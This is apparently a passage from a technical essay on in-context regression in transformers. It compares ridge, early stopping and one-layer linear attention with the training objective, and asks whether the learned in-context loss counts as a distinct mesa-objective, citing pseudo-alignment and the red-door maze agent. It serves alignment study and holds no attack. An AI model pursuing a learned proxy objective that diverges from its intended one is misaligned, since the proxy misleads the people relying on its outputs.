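The match between ridge and the posterior mean depends on the Gaussian assumption. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, note that $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ (which they rescale by the number of examples) is the best ridge penalty even for other distributions with the same means and variances. But for those distributions, another method may do better than ridge with any penalty. Suppose the hidden weight is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, which also gives a variance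 of 1. With unit noise and the single example (1, 4), ridge with $\lambda = 1$ gives $w = 2$, a weight that no task has. The posterior mean is about 0.999, because the example makes $w_* = 1$ almost certain. Panwar and colleagues trained transformers on a noise-free, many-dimensional version of this task, among others.

### One example in one dimension and in two

The numbers from here on are illustrations rather than measurements from trained networks. They use Gaussian tasks with $\sigma^2 = \tau^2 = 1$, so $\lambda = 1$, and queries whose average square is 1. The prompt contains one example, with input 1 and target 2. The posterior mean is 1 and the remaining variance is ½, so the three losses are

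$$\ell_P(w) = (2-w)^2, \qquad r_P(w) = (2-w)^2 + w^2, \qquad L_P(w) = (w-1)^2 + 1.5.$$

| Candidate $w$ | In-context squared error | Ridge loss | Per-prompt expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 |

Plain least squares gives $w = 2$, which fits the example perfectly but has an expected loss of 2.5 on the next query. Ridge gives $w = 1$, with an expected loss of 1.5. Least squares does worse because the target is the sum of the hidden weight and the noise, which have the same variance, so on average half of any observed target is noise. Its expected loss is no better than that of $w = 0$, which does not use the example at all.

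The objection's claim that lowering the error on the examples lowers the error that training scores is true here from $w = 0$ to $w = 1$, where both errors fall. It fails from $w = 1$ to $w = 2$, where the in-context error falls to zero but the expected loss rises by 1. Plain least squares and the per-prompt expected loss are both built from squared errors, but here they give different rankings of $w$ and have different minimisers.

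Ridge does much better, since in this example $r_P(w) = 2L_P(w) - 1$, so the ridge loss and the expected loss rank all candidates identically. This is specific to one dimension, where two upward-opening parabolas with the same minimiser both rank candidates by their distance from it.

Now let the inputs have two entries. The single example has input (1, 0) and target 2, and the queries have identity covariance, meaning that the two entries are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The example carries no information about the second weight, so the posterior mean is (1, 0). The losses are

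$$r_P(w) = 2(w_1 - 1)^2 + w_2^2 + 2, \qquad L_P(w) = (w_1 - 1)^2 + w_2^2 + 2.5.$$

The ridge loss and the expected loss rank the candidates (1, 1.2) and (2, 0) in opposite orders. The ridge loss is lower for (1, 1.2), at 3.44 against 4, while the expected loss is lower for (2, 0), at 3.5 against 3.94. The rankings differ because the ridge loss counts an error in the first weight twice as heavily as one in the second, whereas the queries test both weights equally. The first weight counts for more in the ridge loss because both the example and the penalty contribute to the curvature in that direction.

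A different distribution of queries could remove the disagreement for this prompt, but not for all prompts, because the matrix $C$ is the same for every prompt while $X^\top X$ changes with the examples. So in more than one dimension, the ridge loss and the per-prompt expected loss have the same minimiser on every training prompt but rank other weights differently on some of them. This difference has no effect on a network that reaches the minimiser, but it would affect one that could only choose between (1, 1.2) and (2, 0).

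Many of the regression experiments have no noise, which strengthens the case for plain least squares. As $\sigma^2$ shrinks to zero, so does $\lambda$, and with enough independent examples all three losses are lowest at the true vector $w_*$. With too few examples, the expected loss can still differ between vectors that fit equally well. If the example with input (1, 0) and target 2 has no noise, every vector $(2, b)$ brings $\ell_P$ to zero. The expected loss of such a vector is $b^2 + 1$, which is lowest at $b = 0$.

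Panwar and colleagues point out that under a Gaussian prior the posterior mean in such cases is the shortest vector that fits the examples. Starting gradient descent at zero can have the same effect as this prior. If it runs until it fits the examples, it reaches the same vector, because each step moves $w$ only along the example inputs.

### When the tasks change

Suppose researchers train a network until it behaves exactly like ridge with $\lambda = 1$, and then test it on tasks whose weights have variance 9 instead of 1. The noise stays the same. The right penalty is now 1/9, and for the example (1, 2) the best weight is

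$$\frac{2}{1 + 1/9} = 1.8.$$

The network still gives $w = 1$. Its expected loss is 2.54, compared with 1.9 for the best choice, an excess of $(1.8 - 1)^2 = 0.64$. Plain least squares, which was clearly worse under the training distribution, now has an excess of only 0.04. The ridge loss and the expected loss had the same minimiser in training but have different ones after the shift.

Other shifts leave the agreement intact. If the task and noise variances both rise to 9, their ratio is still 1 and the old penalty is still right, although all the errors are larger. Changing the queries doesn't move the minimiser either. Someone who claims that two objectives agree after a shift therefore has to specify the shift.

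A change of units can be enough to separate them. *Linear Model and Extensions* notes that ridge, unlike ordinary least squares, gives different results when the inputs are rescaled. If an experimenter records every input in units half as large, the example (1, 2) becomes (2, 2) and a query of 1 becomes a query of 2. Ridge with $\lambda = 1$ then gives $w = 0.8$ and predicts 1.6 for that query instead of 1. The underlying task is the same, but the penalty now corresponds to a different prior over tasks.

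These examples assume that the network's penalty is fixed. A network trained on tasks with many different variances might learn to estimate the variance from the prompt and adjust its penalty, at least when the prompt contains enough examples.

### One prediction, two possible inner losses

A network that gives $w = 1$ on the example (1, 2) may be minimising the ridge loss, or it may be taking one step of gradient descent on plain least squares. With the factor of ½ restored, the least-squares loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(2-w)^2$, and its gradient at $w = 0$ is −2, so a step of size 0.5 from there also gives $w = 1$.

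This output fits both "it minimises the ridge loss" and "it partly minimises least squares". On the first description, the inner loss has the same minimiser as the per-prompt expected loss. On the second, the inner loss is minimised at 2, and the network makes the best prediction only because it stops halfway. Whether the network counts as having a distinct mesa-objective could therefore depend on which description is right, even though its prediction is the same under both.

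Statisticians call the second procedure early stopping. Halting gradient descent before it reaches the minimum keeps $w$ closer to its starting point, much as a penalty on large weights would. For small enough steps of constant size and a start at zero, Ali and colleagues proved that every iterate exactly minimises least squares plus some quadratic penalty. With a single example whose input is $x$, and $k$ steps of size $\epsilon$, their result gives the penalty

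$$q = \frac{x^2}{(1 - \epsilon x^2)^{-k} - 1}.$$

For $x = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, one step corresponds to a penalty of 1, two steps to 1/3 and three steps to 1/7. If the noise has variance 1, these are the right penalties for tasks whose weights have variances of 1, 3 and 7. On this kind of prompt, the outputs of a network that takes more steps would look like those of a network whose prior allows larger weights.

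*On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) extended this to step sizes that vary from step to step, apart from a technical exception. It also proved a partial converse, that a single gradient step on plain least squares can reach the ridge solution exactly if the step size can differ between the principal directions of the example inputs. In the one-dimensional example, the paper's formula gives the step of 0.5 used above. In higher dimensions, using different step sizes for different directions amounts to preconditioning.

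More prompts would help distinguish the two descriptions. On the example (0.5, 1), ridge with $\lambda = 1$ gives $w = 0.4$, while one step of size 0.5 gives 0.25. On the example (2, 4), ridge gives 1.6, while the step overshoots to 4. A researcher could therefore vary the size of the inputs to tell a network that always applies the same penalty from one that always takes the same step.

But this test compares a fixed penalty with a fixed step, so it can't rule out every other inner loss. The step of 0.5 is equivalent to a penalty of 1.75 on the example (0.5, 1) and to a penalty of −2 on the example (2, 4). (Sonthalia and colleagues note that very large steps have the effect of a negative penalty.) Someone could therefore always describe the single step as the complete minimisation of a loss whose penalty depends on the inputs. That description is clumsier, which is a reason to prefer the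 simpler one, but we can't rule it out from the outputs alone. We would need evidence about the network's internals.

Low training loss isn't enough to determine which method a network uses, either. Ali and colleagues compared ridge with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. No single penalty makes ridge match gradient flow in every direction. But when both are tuned optimally for the task distribution, gradient flow's average squared error is at most 1.22 times ridge's. This excludes noise in the query's target, which adds equally to both errors and brings the ratio closer to 1. Training may therefore put only weak pressure on a network to use one method over the other.

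### The base objective on data that training never scored

The excess loss of 0.64 rests on the assumption that the base objective after the shift is the expected squared error on the new tasks. Training never scored the network on those tasks, so the base objective may not have a definite value there.

A LessWrong question titled *[Probably a noob question]* raises this problem for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its base objective could be "predict the next word", "predict the next word, supposing that this is typical internet text from 2019", or "predict the next word" supposing that the text is a random sample from the training dataset. The poster thinks the last version best matches what the developers did. But that version doesn't define how well GPT-3 performs on text outside the dataset, so pseudo-alignment becomes impossible by definition.

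The regression network's excess loss depends on how we define the base objective. If the base objective is squared error on whatever tasks come up, the network that gives $w = 1$ has an excess loss of 0.64 after the variance rises to 9. If it is squared error assuming that tasks have variance 1, then $w = 1$ is still the best choice and the excess is zero. If it covers only prompts that training scored, the excess is undefined.

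In reply to the question, one commenter accepts that there is no fact of the matter about data outside the training set, and doesn't see this as a problem. People can ask what signal GPT-3 would have received on such data, the commenter says, but it received none. This correctly describes training, and a natural further argument is that a score nobody gave cannot have influenced the network.

This reading is too strict as a definition of the base objective, though. Training scores a finite number of prompts, and a fresh prompt from the same distribution will almost certainly differ from all of them, so the base objective would have no value even on an ordinary test prompt. Defining the objective as an expectation over the training distribution solves that problem, but the definition doesn't specify which distribution to use after a shift.

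The alternative is to keep the formula and apply it to the new data. Hubinger and colleagues seem to need something like this, since their definition of pseudo-alignment refers to data that a system might encounter in testing, deployment or further training. This is easy in their maze example, because "1 for reaching a door" has a clear meaning when the door is blue.

*Outer vs inner misalignment*, another LessWrong post, points out that people can only classify a failure as an inner one (where the system competently pursues something that the original reward function scores poorly) if they evaluate that reward function in the new environment. This makes sense if the new environment is similar to the old one or the reward function is fairly general, but under a large shift there may be many reasonable ways to extend the function. The regression case is close to ideal because the experimenter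 can draw tasks with variance 9, generate the missing targets and compute the squared error exactly as before.

*[Probably a noob question]* suggests a compromise for harder cases: list the reasonable readings of the base objective and look for systems that are misaligned with all of them. The ridge network doesn't clearly meet this demanding standard. It does badly on the new tasks but perfectly on the reading that assumes a variance of 1, and nothing in the prompt (1, 2) contradicts that assumption. The case is different for the agent that heads for red objects, because a blue door visible in the maze contradicts the assumption that all its doors are red.

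Another commenter in the same thread would rather ask for a "training story", an account of what kind of model the developers want and why their training should produce it. The commenter still defends the older terms for cases where developers want a model that optimizes a specified objective, but argues that people usually hope language models will generalize in some other way. In-context regression is closer to the case where the older terms work, since the researchers do want low squared error.

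*Outer vs inner misalignment* also offers a definition that doesn't require extending the reward function. It classifies failures by their main cause, which may be incorrect training rewards or inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training to one way of generalizing when several would score equally well. The maze agent's failure comes mainly from inductive biases, because heading for doors and heading for red things earned the same reward in training.

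The ridge network's answer, by contrast, did not depend on inductive bias, because prompts like (1, 2) occur under the training distribution too, and any network with the lowest possible training loss gives $w = 1$ on them. The training losses were also correct for the tasks the experimenter chose, so the experimenter would have had to choose different tasks to get 1.8.

For in-context regression, applying the same formula to new data is the better of the two answers. It matches how researchers test these networks, and without it, asking whether the objectives agree after a shift would be meaningless. But the network had no way to meet this standard. The best choice, 1.8, depends on tasks now having variance 9, which the network could not have learned from the training data or from a single example.

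## The prior and regularizer that training builds in

The ridge network in that example needs a penalty of 1, which must come from the weights because the prompt (1, 2) doesn't supply it. The weights must also supply the linear model from which the fit starts, the size of each step, and the preconditioner. If training tunes these settings to one distribution, they may be wrong for another.

The starting model is the simplest case. Suppose the hidden weights average 5 instead of 0, with the same variance of 1 and the same unit noise. The best answer to the prompt (1, 2) is then 3.5, halfway between the example's 2 and the prior mean of 5, compared with 1 when the average was 0. Most experiments draw tasks around zero, which makes zero the right starting point, but a network can also learn where to start. Zhang and Cao (2026) report in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression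 via Normalized Gradient Descent* that work from 2024 showed an attention layer followed by an ordinary feed-forward block can simulate a gradient step from a learned starting model.

### Which standard method a trained network resembles

Much of the early evidence on these settings comes from Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* They trained ordinary softmax transformers on linear tasks, mostly with eight-dimensional inputs, and measured how far the predictions were from those of textbook methods, including nearest neighbours, a single gradient step, ridge regression and exact least squares.

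On noise-free tasks, their main 16-layer transformer agreed closely with least squares for almost any number of examples (normalized squared difference below 0.01). With fewer than eight examples, many linear models fit the prompt perfectly, and the transformer's predictions matched those of the linear model with the smallest weights. Since all of these linear models fit the examples equally well, the preference for small weights must come from training, where the tasks were centred on zero.

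They then added noise and varied its variance and that of the hidden weights. For every combination they tested, the ridge penalty that best described the transformer was the noise variance divided by the weight variance, as the Gaussian derivation predicts, so the transformers had in effect learned the right penalty for their training distribution.

Smaller networks matched the best predictor for their training tasks less closely. On noise-free tasks, one-layer transformers were closest to a single gradient step, though the match was still poor. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. The best penalty for noise-free tasks is zero, so the task distribution doesn't explain why networks with two to four layers resembled ridge regression. They probably did so because few layers allow only a few steps, and stopping early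 acts like a penalty. If so, a network's regularizer depends on its size as well as its training data.

Akyürek and colleagues also used probes, which are small networks trained to predict a chosen quantity from another network's activations. In a four-dimensional task, a probe could recover the sum of targets times inputs from about layer 7, and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. Probes did much worse on a control model whose task didn't require learning from the prompt. This suggests that the larger transformers compute an explicit linear model, which the constructed linear-attention layer never does. The probe results are weaker evidence than a match between weights, though, because a probe can recover information that the network doesn't use.

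### The step that training gives a single layer

In 2023 three groups worked out what the best possible single layer of linear attention does. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, studied noisy tasks whose inputs and hidden weights both come from standard Gaussians. They proved that any layer with the lowest possible training loss takes one gradient step on least squares, starting from zero, with one particular step size. They express this step size as a ratio of two averages over training prompts. For their Gaussian tasks, the ratio works out to

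$$\eta = \frac{1}{n + d + 1 + \sigma^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The step is smaller when there are more dimensions or more noise, and it is the same for every prompt of a given length, whatever the prompt contains.

With one dimension, one example and unit noise, the step size is 1/4. The ridge solution, which is the best answer, uses a penalty of 1. The table compares the step with the ridge solution on three prompts that all fit the rule "double the input".

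| Prompt | Weight from the trained layer | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 0.125 | 0.4 |
| (1, 2) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | 1.6 |

The layer's weight is too small when the input is small and too large when the input is large. Training produces a small step because overshooting on large inputs increases the loss so much. Even on its training distribution, a single layer misses the minimiser of the per-prompt expected loss on nearly every prompt. Mahankali and colleagues note that this is unavoidable, because the ridge solution requires inverting a matrix built from the prompt's inputs, which one layer of linear attention can't do.

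A proof about the best layer doesn't show that training will find it. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, closed this gap for noise-free tasks. They proved that gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, from a suitable random start, reaches a layer that predicts

$$\hat y = x_q^\top\,\Gamma^{-1} b, \qquad \Gamma = \left(1+\frac{1}{N}\right)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\,I.$$

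Here $b$ is the average of target times input over the $M$ examples in the current prompt, $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of their variances, and $N$ is the number of examples in each training prompt. The prompt contributes the query and $b$. The weights contribute $\Gamma^{-1}$, which stays fixed after training. (*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* used $b$ without $\Gamma^{-1}$ as one of its simple baselines.)

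The one-dimensional case shows where $\Gamma$ comes from. Let the training inputs have variance $v$, and let $s$ be the average squared input in a prompt. Each target is $w_*x_i$, so $b$ equals $s\,w_*$. If the layer multiplies this by a fixed number $g$, it predicts $g\,s\,w_*x_q$, which is right only when $gs = 1$. The layer can't adjust $g$ to each prompt's $s$, so training minimises the average of $(gs-1)^2$, and the best choice is

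$$g = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]} = \frac{v}{v^2(1+2/N)} = \frac{1}{v(1+2/N)}.$$

This is $1/\Gamma$ in one dimension. If $s$ always equaled $v$, the best $g$ would be $1/v$. The extra $2/N$ shrinks the prediction to account for variation in $s$ between prompts.

In higher dimensions the allowance can be large. With standard Gaussian inputs, the average prediction is $N/(N+d+1)$ times the right value, which for 20 dimensions and 40 examples is 40/61, or about two thirds. Giving the layer a much longer prompt after training doesn't remove the allowance, because $\Gamma$ contains the training length $N$ and not the current length $M$. As $M$ grows without limit, the prediction in this example settles at about two thirds of the right value. The effect of an ordinary ridge penalty, by contrast, fades as examples accumulate. Zhang and colleagues conclude more generally that a layer trained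 on prompts of finite length keeps some error however many examples it later receives.

Ahn et al. independently derived the same matrix and interpreted it as a preconditioner with a built-in regularizer. The part proportional to $\Lambda$ compensates for differences in variance, so directions in which the inputs vary little still get large enough steps. The trace term adds the same amount in every direction, so it matters most where the inputs vary least. If the inputs have variance 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and training prompts have ten examples, the diagonal entries of $\Gamma$ are 1.21 and 0.22. On average, the layer then recovers about 83% of the hidden weight in the first direction and 45% in the second.

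The results are less complete for models with more layers. Ahn et al. proved that the training loss has points with gradients arbitrarily close to zero at which each layer takes a gradient step preconditioned by a multiple of $\Lambda^{-1}$. They didn't prove that these points have the lowest loss, but an experiment suggests that training finds them. They trained three-layer linear transformers on five-dimensional tasks with 20 examples, using five input covariances. The loss fell almost to zero, and the learned matrices approached multiples of $\Lambda^{-1}$.

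Newton's method would use the inverse of the matrix formed from the current prompt's inputs, whereas the trained layers use the inverse of that matrix's average over the training distribution. Ahn et al. similarly contrast the learned step sizes, which suit the distribution of problems, with those of Adagrad, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes to the individual problem.

### When the true functions are not linear

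So far the tasks have been linear, and so has the model that the layer fits, but linear tasks need not be the reason the model is linear. Mahankali and colleagues proved that when the tasks are nonlinear, the best single layer of linear attention still takes one gradient step on linear least squares, although the step size may change. They required only that the distribution of functions stay the same when the inputs are rotated or the function's sign is flipped. Neural networks of any depth with random Gaussian weights in their first and last layers meet this condition.

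For example, suppose that every hidden function is either $x^3$ or $-x^3$, with equal probability, and that there is no noise. One example with a nonzero input would identify the function and allow every query to be answered exactly. The trained layer instead fits a straight line. With standard Gaussian inputs and long prompts, its slope approaches 3 or −3, the slope of the best linear approximation. When the function is $x^3$, the layer then predicts 3 for a query of 1, where the right answer is 1, and 6 for a query of 2, where the right answer is 8.

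This complicates the claim that the in-context loss is just the training loss applied to the prompt. The training loss is the squared error of the network's predictions, whether or not they come from a linear model. The restriction to linear models comes from the architecture. Still, the layer has the lowest training loss its architecture allows, so the result doesn't show that the layer optimizes for anything other than low error.

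### Inputs on a different scale

The fixed matrix causes a larger error when the test inputs have a different covariance from the training inputs (covariate shift). In one dimension, with long training prompts and training inputs of variance 1, $\Gamma$ is close to 1. If the layer then receives a long prompt whose inputs have variance 4, the average of $y_i x_i$ is close to $4w_*$. The layer multiplies this average by $1/\Gamma \approx 1$, so it predicts about four times the right value. For example, if the rule is "double the input" and the query is 3, the layer predicts about 24 instead of 6.

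More examples don't fix the error, because they bring the average closer to $4w_*$ rather than $w_*$. In this noise-free case, least squares would need only one nonzero example to answer every query exactly. Zhang and colleagues give the general rule that multiplying the inputs by $c$ multiplies the layer's prediction by about $c^2$ relative to the right answer. They conclude that the layer's algorithm is not ordinary least squares, even though the two can look alike on the training distribution.

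The layer's step also increases the in-context loss. Averaged over the examples, the loss in this prompt is $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4\,(2-w)^2$, which is 8 at the starting model $w=0$. The step moves the model to $w=8$, where the loss is 72. The same step would have nearly removed the error on a training prompt.

Zhang and colleagues found that varying the input covariance during training doesn't fix the problem for a single layer. In their example, the input variance in each direction changes from prompt to prompt, following an exponential distribution with mean 1. With very long prompts, the trained layer's prediction in each direction is the right value multiplied by a third of the prompt's variance in that direction. The prediction is correct only when that variance is 3, and at the average variance of 1 it is a third of the right value. The layer can learn only one matrix, and no single matrix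 works for all the prompts.

Larger networks do better. The same researchers trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on 20-dimensional tasks, with either one fixed input covariance or many. Those trained on the fixed covariance handled varied covariances when the inputs weren't too large, but failed when the researchers multiplied the variances by 4 or 9. Those trained on varied covariances did better on the large inputs, but still fell short of least squares at a factor of 9. So the factor-of-four error is specific to one linear layer, but larger networks are also sensitive to the scale of their inputs.

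(Errors also jumped when test prompts were longer than any training prompt. Zhang and colleagues suspect the position markers, since training never adjusts the markers for positions that it never uses. That would be a failure of the network's machinery and would have little to do with its prior.)

### Tasks unlike the training tasks

Zhang and colleagues also found shifts that the single layer tolerates. If the input distribution stays the same and prompts are long, the layer predicts accurately for any hidden weight vector, even one that was very unlikely in training. Noise in the targets averages out. If the targets follow a nonlinear function, the layer's predictions approach those of the best linear approximation. Queries can also come from a different distribution than the examples, because with enough examples the layer's fitted model is nearly right in every direction.

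With the one-example prompt (1, 2), raising the weight variance from 1 to 9 gave the ridge network an excess loss of 0.64. With many examples, the data largely determine the answer, so a wrong prior over tasks adds little loss. But a wrong assumption about the inputs adds just as much loss for the single layer with a million examples as with a hundred.

However, the tolerance for new tasks depends on long prompts. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) calculates the error of a linear-attention layer when prompts are only a few times as long as the number of dimensions and the training and test tasks have different covariances. The hidden weights may vary a lot in some directions and little in others, and a layer trained on such tasks learns to shrink its predictions more in the directions where the weights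 were usually small.

A two-dimensional calculation shows roughly how large the effect is. The inputs have variance 1 in both directions, and the hidden weights have variance 1.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. For noise-free prompts with ten examples, the best single layer recovers on average 83% of the weight in the first direction and 48% in the second. If test tasks vary mostly in the second direction, the layer will miss about half of the weight that matters. With 1,000 examples per prompt in both training and testing, it recovers about 99% or more in both directions, which agrees with the earlier result for long prompts.

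Letey and colleagues turned their formula into a measure of mismatch between training and test tasks, and tested it on a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and feed-forward blocks. Across test distributions, the measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the transformer's errors. A much cruder measure, which uses only the two covariance matrices, reached 0.96. The details of the formula may therefore not matter much for nonlinear transformers, but these models still make larger errors in directions that training tasks rarely used.

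The analysis also shows that a shift between training and test tasks can reduce the error. Given enough training prompts and a fixed overall size of the hidden weights, the layer does best when all the test tasks lie along the direction in which the training tasks varied most, and it does better on those tasks than on the ones it was trained for. The best prior also isn't always the true distribution of tasks. When training includes few distinct tasks, it can be better to train on a more concentrated distribution than the one the layer will be tested on, because the layer then learns a few important directions well.

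### When the targets are classes

If the in-context loss follows from the task, a different kind of task should produce a different loss. Classification is a good test, because squared error is an odd way to score a choice between two classes. In the work mentioned above, Zhang and Cao gave each example a label $y_i$ of 1 or −1, depending on which side of a hidden boundary the input falls. They define the in-context loss as

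$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-y_i\,\theta^\top x_i},$$

where $\theta$ is the current classifier. The loss is small when every example is well on the correct side of the boundary. (Strictly speaking, logistic regression uses a slightly different loss that behaves similarly for well-classified examples.)

Softmax attention suits this loss remarkably well. The gradient of the exponential loss, divided by the loss itself, is

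$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{-y_i\theta^\top x_i}}{\sum_j e^{-y_j\theta^\top x_j}}\;y_i x_i.$$

The fractions are softmax weights, and they are largest for the examples that the current classifier handles worst. If two examples have $y_i\theta^\top x_i$ values of 0 and 2, the first gets a weight of 0.88 and the second 0.12. One attention layer can therefore take an exact step of normalized gradient descent, which divides the gradient by the loss.

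Zhang and Cao then trained a single layer to reproduce one step of ordinary gradient descent on the exponential loss. They proved that it converges to normalized gradient descent instead, and suggest that transformers may discover algorithms different from the one that supervises them. This interpretation seems a little generous, because softmax weights always sum to one and the layer cannot undo this. To match the ordinary step, it would have to multiply the normalized step by each prompt's loss. It can't do this, so it learns a constant step size to compensate, $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\alpha$ is the teacher's step size and $\sigma^2$ is the input variance. The factor $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ is approximately the average loss at a random starting classifier when there are many dimensions. Much as with $\Gamma$, the weights hold an average over training prompts in place of a number that varies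 between prompts.

This built-in constant harms accuracy less than $\Gamma$ does. Applying the trained layer repeatedly turns the classifier toward the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Only the classifier's direction affects which class it picks, so a wrong scale that would quadruple a regression prediction has little effect here. Zhang and Cao could therefore prove that, with enough examples and repetitions, the result is accurate for a broad family of input distributions beyond the one used in training.

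The researchers chose the exponential loss when they chose the teacher, so this shouldn't count as a network producing its own loss. All single-layer results of this kind also share an ambiguity. For labels of 1 and −1 and a start at zero, the gradients of squared error, logistic loss and exponential loss all point in the same direction, along $\sum_i y_i x_i$, so a single step from zero can't show which of the three losses a layer is descending. Zhang and Cao avoid the ambiguity by starting from a random classifier, where the losses weight the examples differently.

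The ambiguity does arise in *In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026), which trained a single layer of linear attention on a logistic loss. The labels were random but more likely to be 1 on one side of the boundary. The different outer loss hardly changes the layer's computation over the examples. Apart from a term that carries no information about the task, the layer sums the inputs weighted by their labels, as a regression layer does, and then converts the result into a probability.

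Their training loss rewards a model for being calibrated, meaning that when it assigns a class a probability of 80%, that class is correct 80% of the time. Rysmakhanov and colleagues found that more training prompts made the layer's predictions less noisy but didn't necessarily improve their calibration. The layer could shift between being underconfident and overconfident depending on the amount of data. A network's built-in settings can thus be somewhat wrong even for the distribution it was trained on.

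### Whether tuning shows fidelity

Someone who thinks the in-context loss is just the training loss in another form can accept nearly all of this. Training chose the penalty, the step size and the preconditioner because they lower the base objective. Mahankali and colleagues prove in a lemma that the training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the linear model the layer effectively applies and the ridge solution for the same prompt. Every part of the layer's computation serves to reduce this distance. Even the layer that gives a third of the right value has the lowest average loss it can achieve. On this view, the tuning shows that the layer serves the base objective and gives no sign of a separate one.

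This reply correctly explains where the settings come from. It also makes a goal unrelated to prediction unlikely in a single trained layer, because the proofs fully explain the layer's predictions. But, as with the maze agent that learned to head for red things, explaining where the network's criterion came from doesn't show that it will agree with the base objective on other data.

The objector also cannot always reply that the network lacked information, as it did with the single example (1, 2). In the covariate-shift case, a long prompt contains thousands of inputs with an average square of 4, which is clear evidence of the change, but the layer still applies a matrix suited to inputs of variance 1.

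Whether this makes its objective distinct depends on how we describe the computation. One description is that the layer takes a fixed-size step on the in-context loss. Its objective is then least squares, and the ninefold increase is a failure by its own standard, so the layer is incompetent rather than misaligned. The other description is that the layer finds the exact minimum of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^\top\Gamma w - w^\top b,$$

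where $b$ is again the prompt's average of target times input. This is the averaged squared error, up to a constant, with the curvature of the prompt's own inputs replaced by $\Gamma$. The layer minimises this loss perfectly on every prompt, including those where it predicts four times the right value. Under the second description its criterion differs from the base objective after the shift, and it has the form of a pseudo-aligned objective.

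The first description seems more natural for a single layer. Training on varied covariances penalised the layer for using the wrong scale, and it still couldn't adapt. It is odd to say a system prefers the wrong scale if it can't use the right one.

The GPT-2-style transformers are a better test because they have more capacity. The same architecture handled large inputs better after training on varied covariances, so the architecture's limits can't fully explain why the fixed-covariance version does worse. Training on one covariance didn't favour a rule that adapts to the inputs over one that assumes their usual scale, and the resulting model fails on larger inputs. This is closer to the red-doors case. But the evidence is only behavioural, and unusually large inputs can also push a nonlinear network's activations outside their normal range, which would cause errors whatever rule the network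 had learned.

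## When the learned prior is not the one the training loss favours

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found that transformers can behave as if they had a different prior from the one that minimises their training loss, even on prompts from the training distribution. This is the best experimental evidence against the claim that the inner and outer objectives must agree on the training data. The earlier examples don't rule out that claim, since the networks' fitting rules went wrong either on data unlike the training data or because a single layer couldn't do any better.

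### A finite pool of training tasks

In most in-context regression experiments, researchers draw a new hidden weight vector for every prompt. Raventós and colleagues instead drew a fixed pool of weight vectors, or tasks, from a standard Gaussian before training, and took every training prompt's task from this pool. Each prompt had new inputs and noise, so the same tasks recurred throughout training even though the same prompt almost certainly never did.

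Most of the experiments used eight-dimensional inputs, up to 16 examples per prompt and a noise variance of 0.25. The main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million prompts, in 500,000 steps of 256 prompts each. With a pool of 32,768 tasks, each task appeared in about 3,900 prompts on average.

The finite pool changes which predictor has the lowest training loss. The best prediction is still the posterior mean, but the prior now gives equal probability to each of the $M$ tasks in the pool and none to any other task. If the pool contains $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$ and the noise variance is $\sigma^2$, the best weight vector for a prompt is

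$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)\top}x_j\right)^2\right).$$

Raventós and colleagues call this the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator. A plainer name is the pool predictor. It averages the pool tasks, giving much more weight to those that fit the examples well. If the tasks came from the whole Gaussian instead, the best predictor would be ridge regression, here with a penalty of 0.25.

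Both predictors score a fit by its squared error on the examples, but they have different priors. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) gives the noise-free version of the pool predictor, which picks the pool task with the smallest sum of squared errors. This is ordinary least squares restricted to a short list of answers.

A pool of two one-dimensional tasks, with weights −1 and 1, shows how much this matters. Suppose the noise has variance 1, so ridge has a penalty of 1, and the prompt contains the example (1, 3). The weight 1 misses the target by 2 and the weight −1 misses it by 4, so their relative probabilities are $e^{-2}$ and $e^{-8}$. The pool predictor therefore puts almost all the probability on the weight 1, and its average weight is about 0.995. Ridge estimates a weight of $3/(1+1) = 1.5$.

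After ten identical examples, the pool predictor gives almost exactly 1 and ridge gives $30/11$, or about 2.73. Ten targets of 3 would require very unlikely noise if the weight were 1, but no weight in the pool explains them better. If the true weight is 3, the pool predictor will be wrong by at least 2 however many examples it receives.

On tasks from the pool, though, the pool predictor is better. With all inputs equal to 1, its average squared error in the weight is about 0.45 after one example and 0.002 after ten, compared with 0.5 and 0.09 for ridge. A network that behaves like ridge therefore has a higher training loss than one that behaves like the pool predictor.

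### The diversity threshold

With pools of up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's loss closely matched the pool predictor's, which was low on pool tasks and high on new ones. With larger pools, its loss moved towards ridge's on both kinds of task. Some of this shift would happen even if the transformer kept matching the pool predictor, because that predictor also approaches ridge as the pool fills the space of tasks. But the transformer approached ridge with far fewer tasks, so it did much better than the pool predictor on new tasks.

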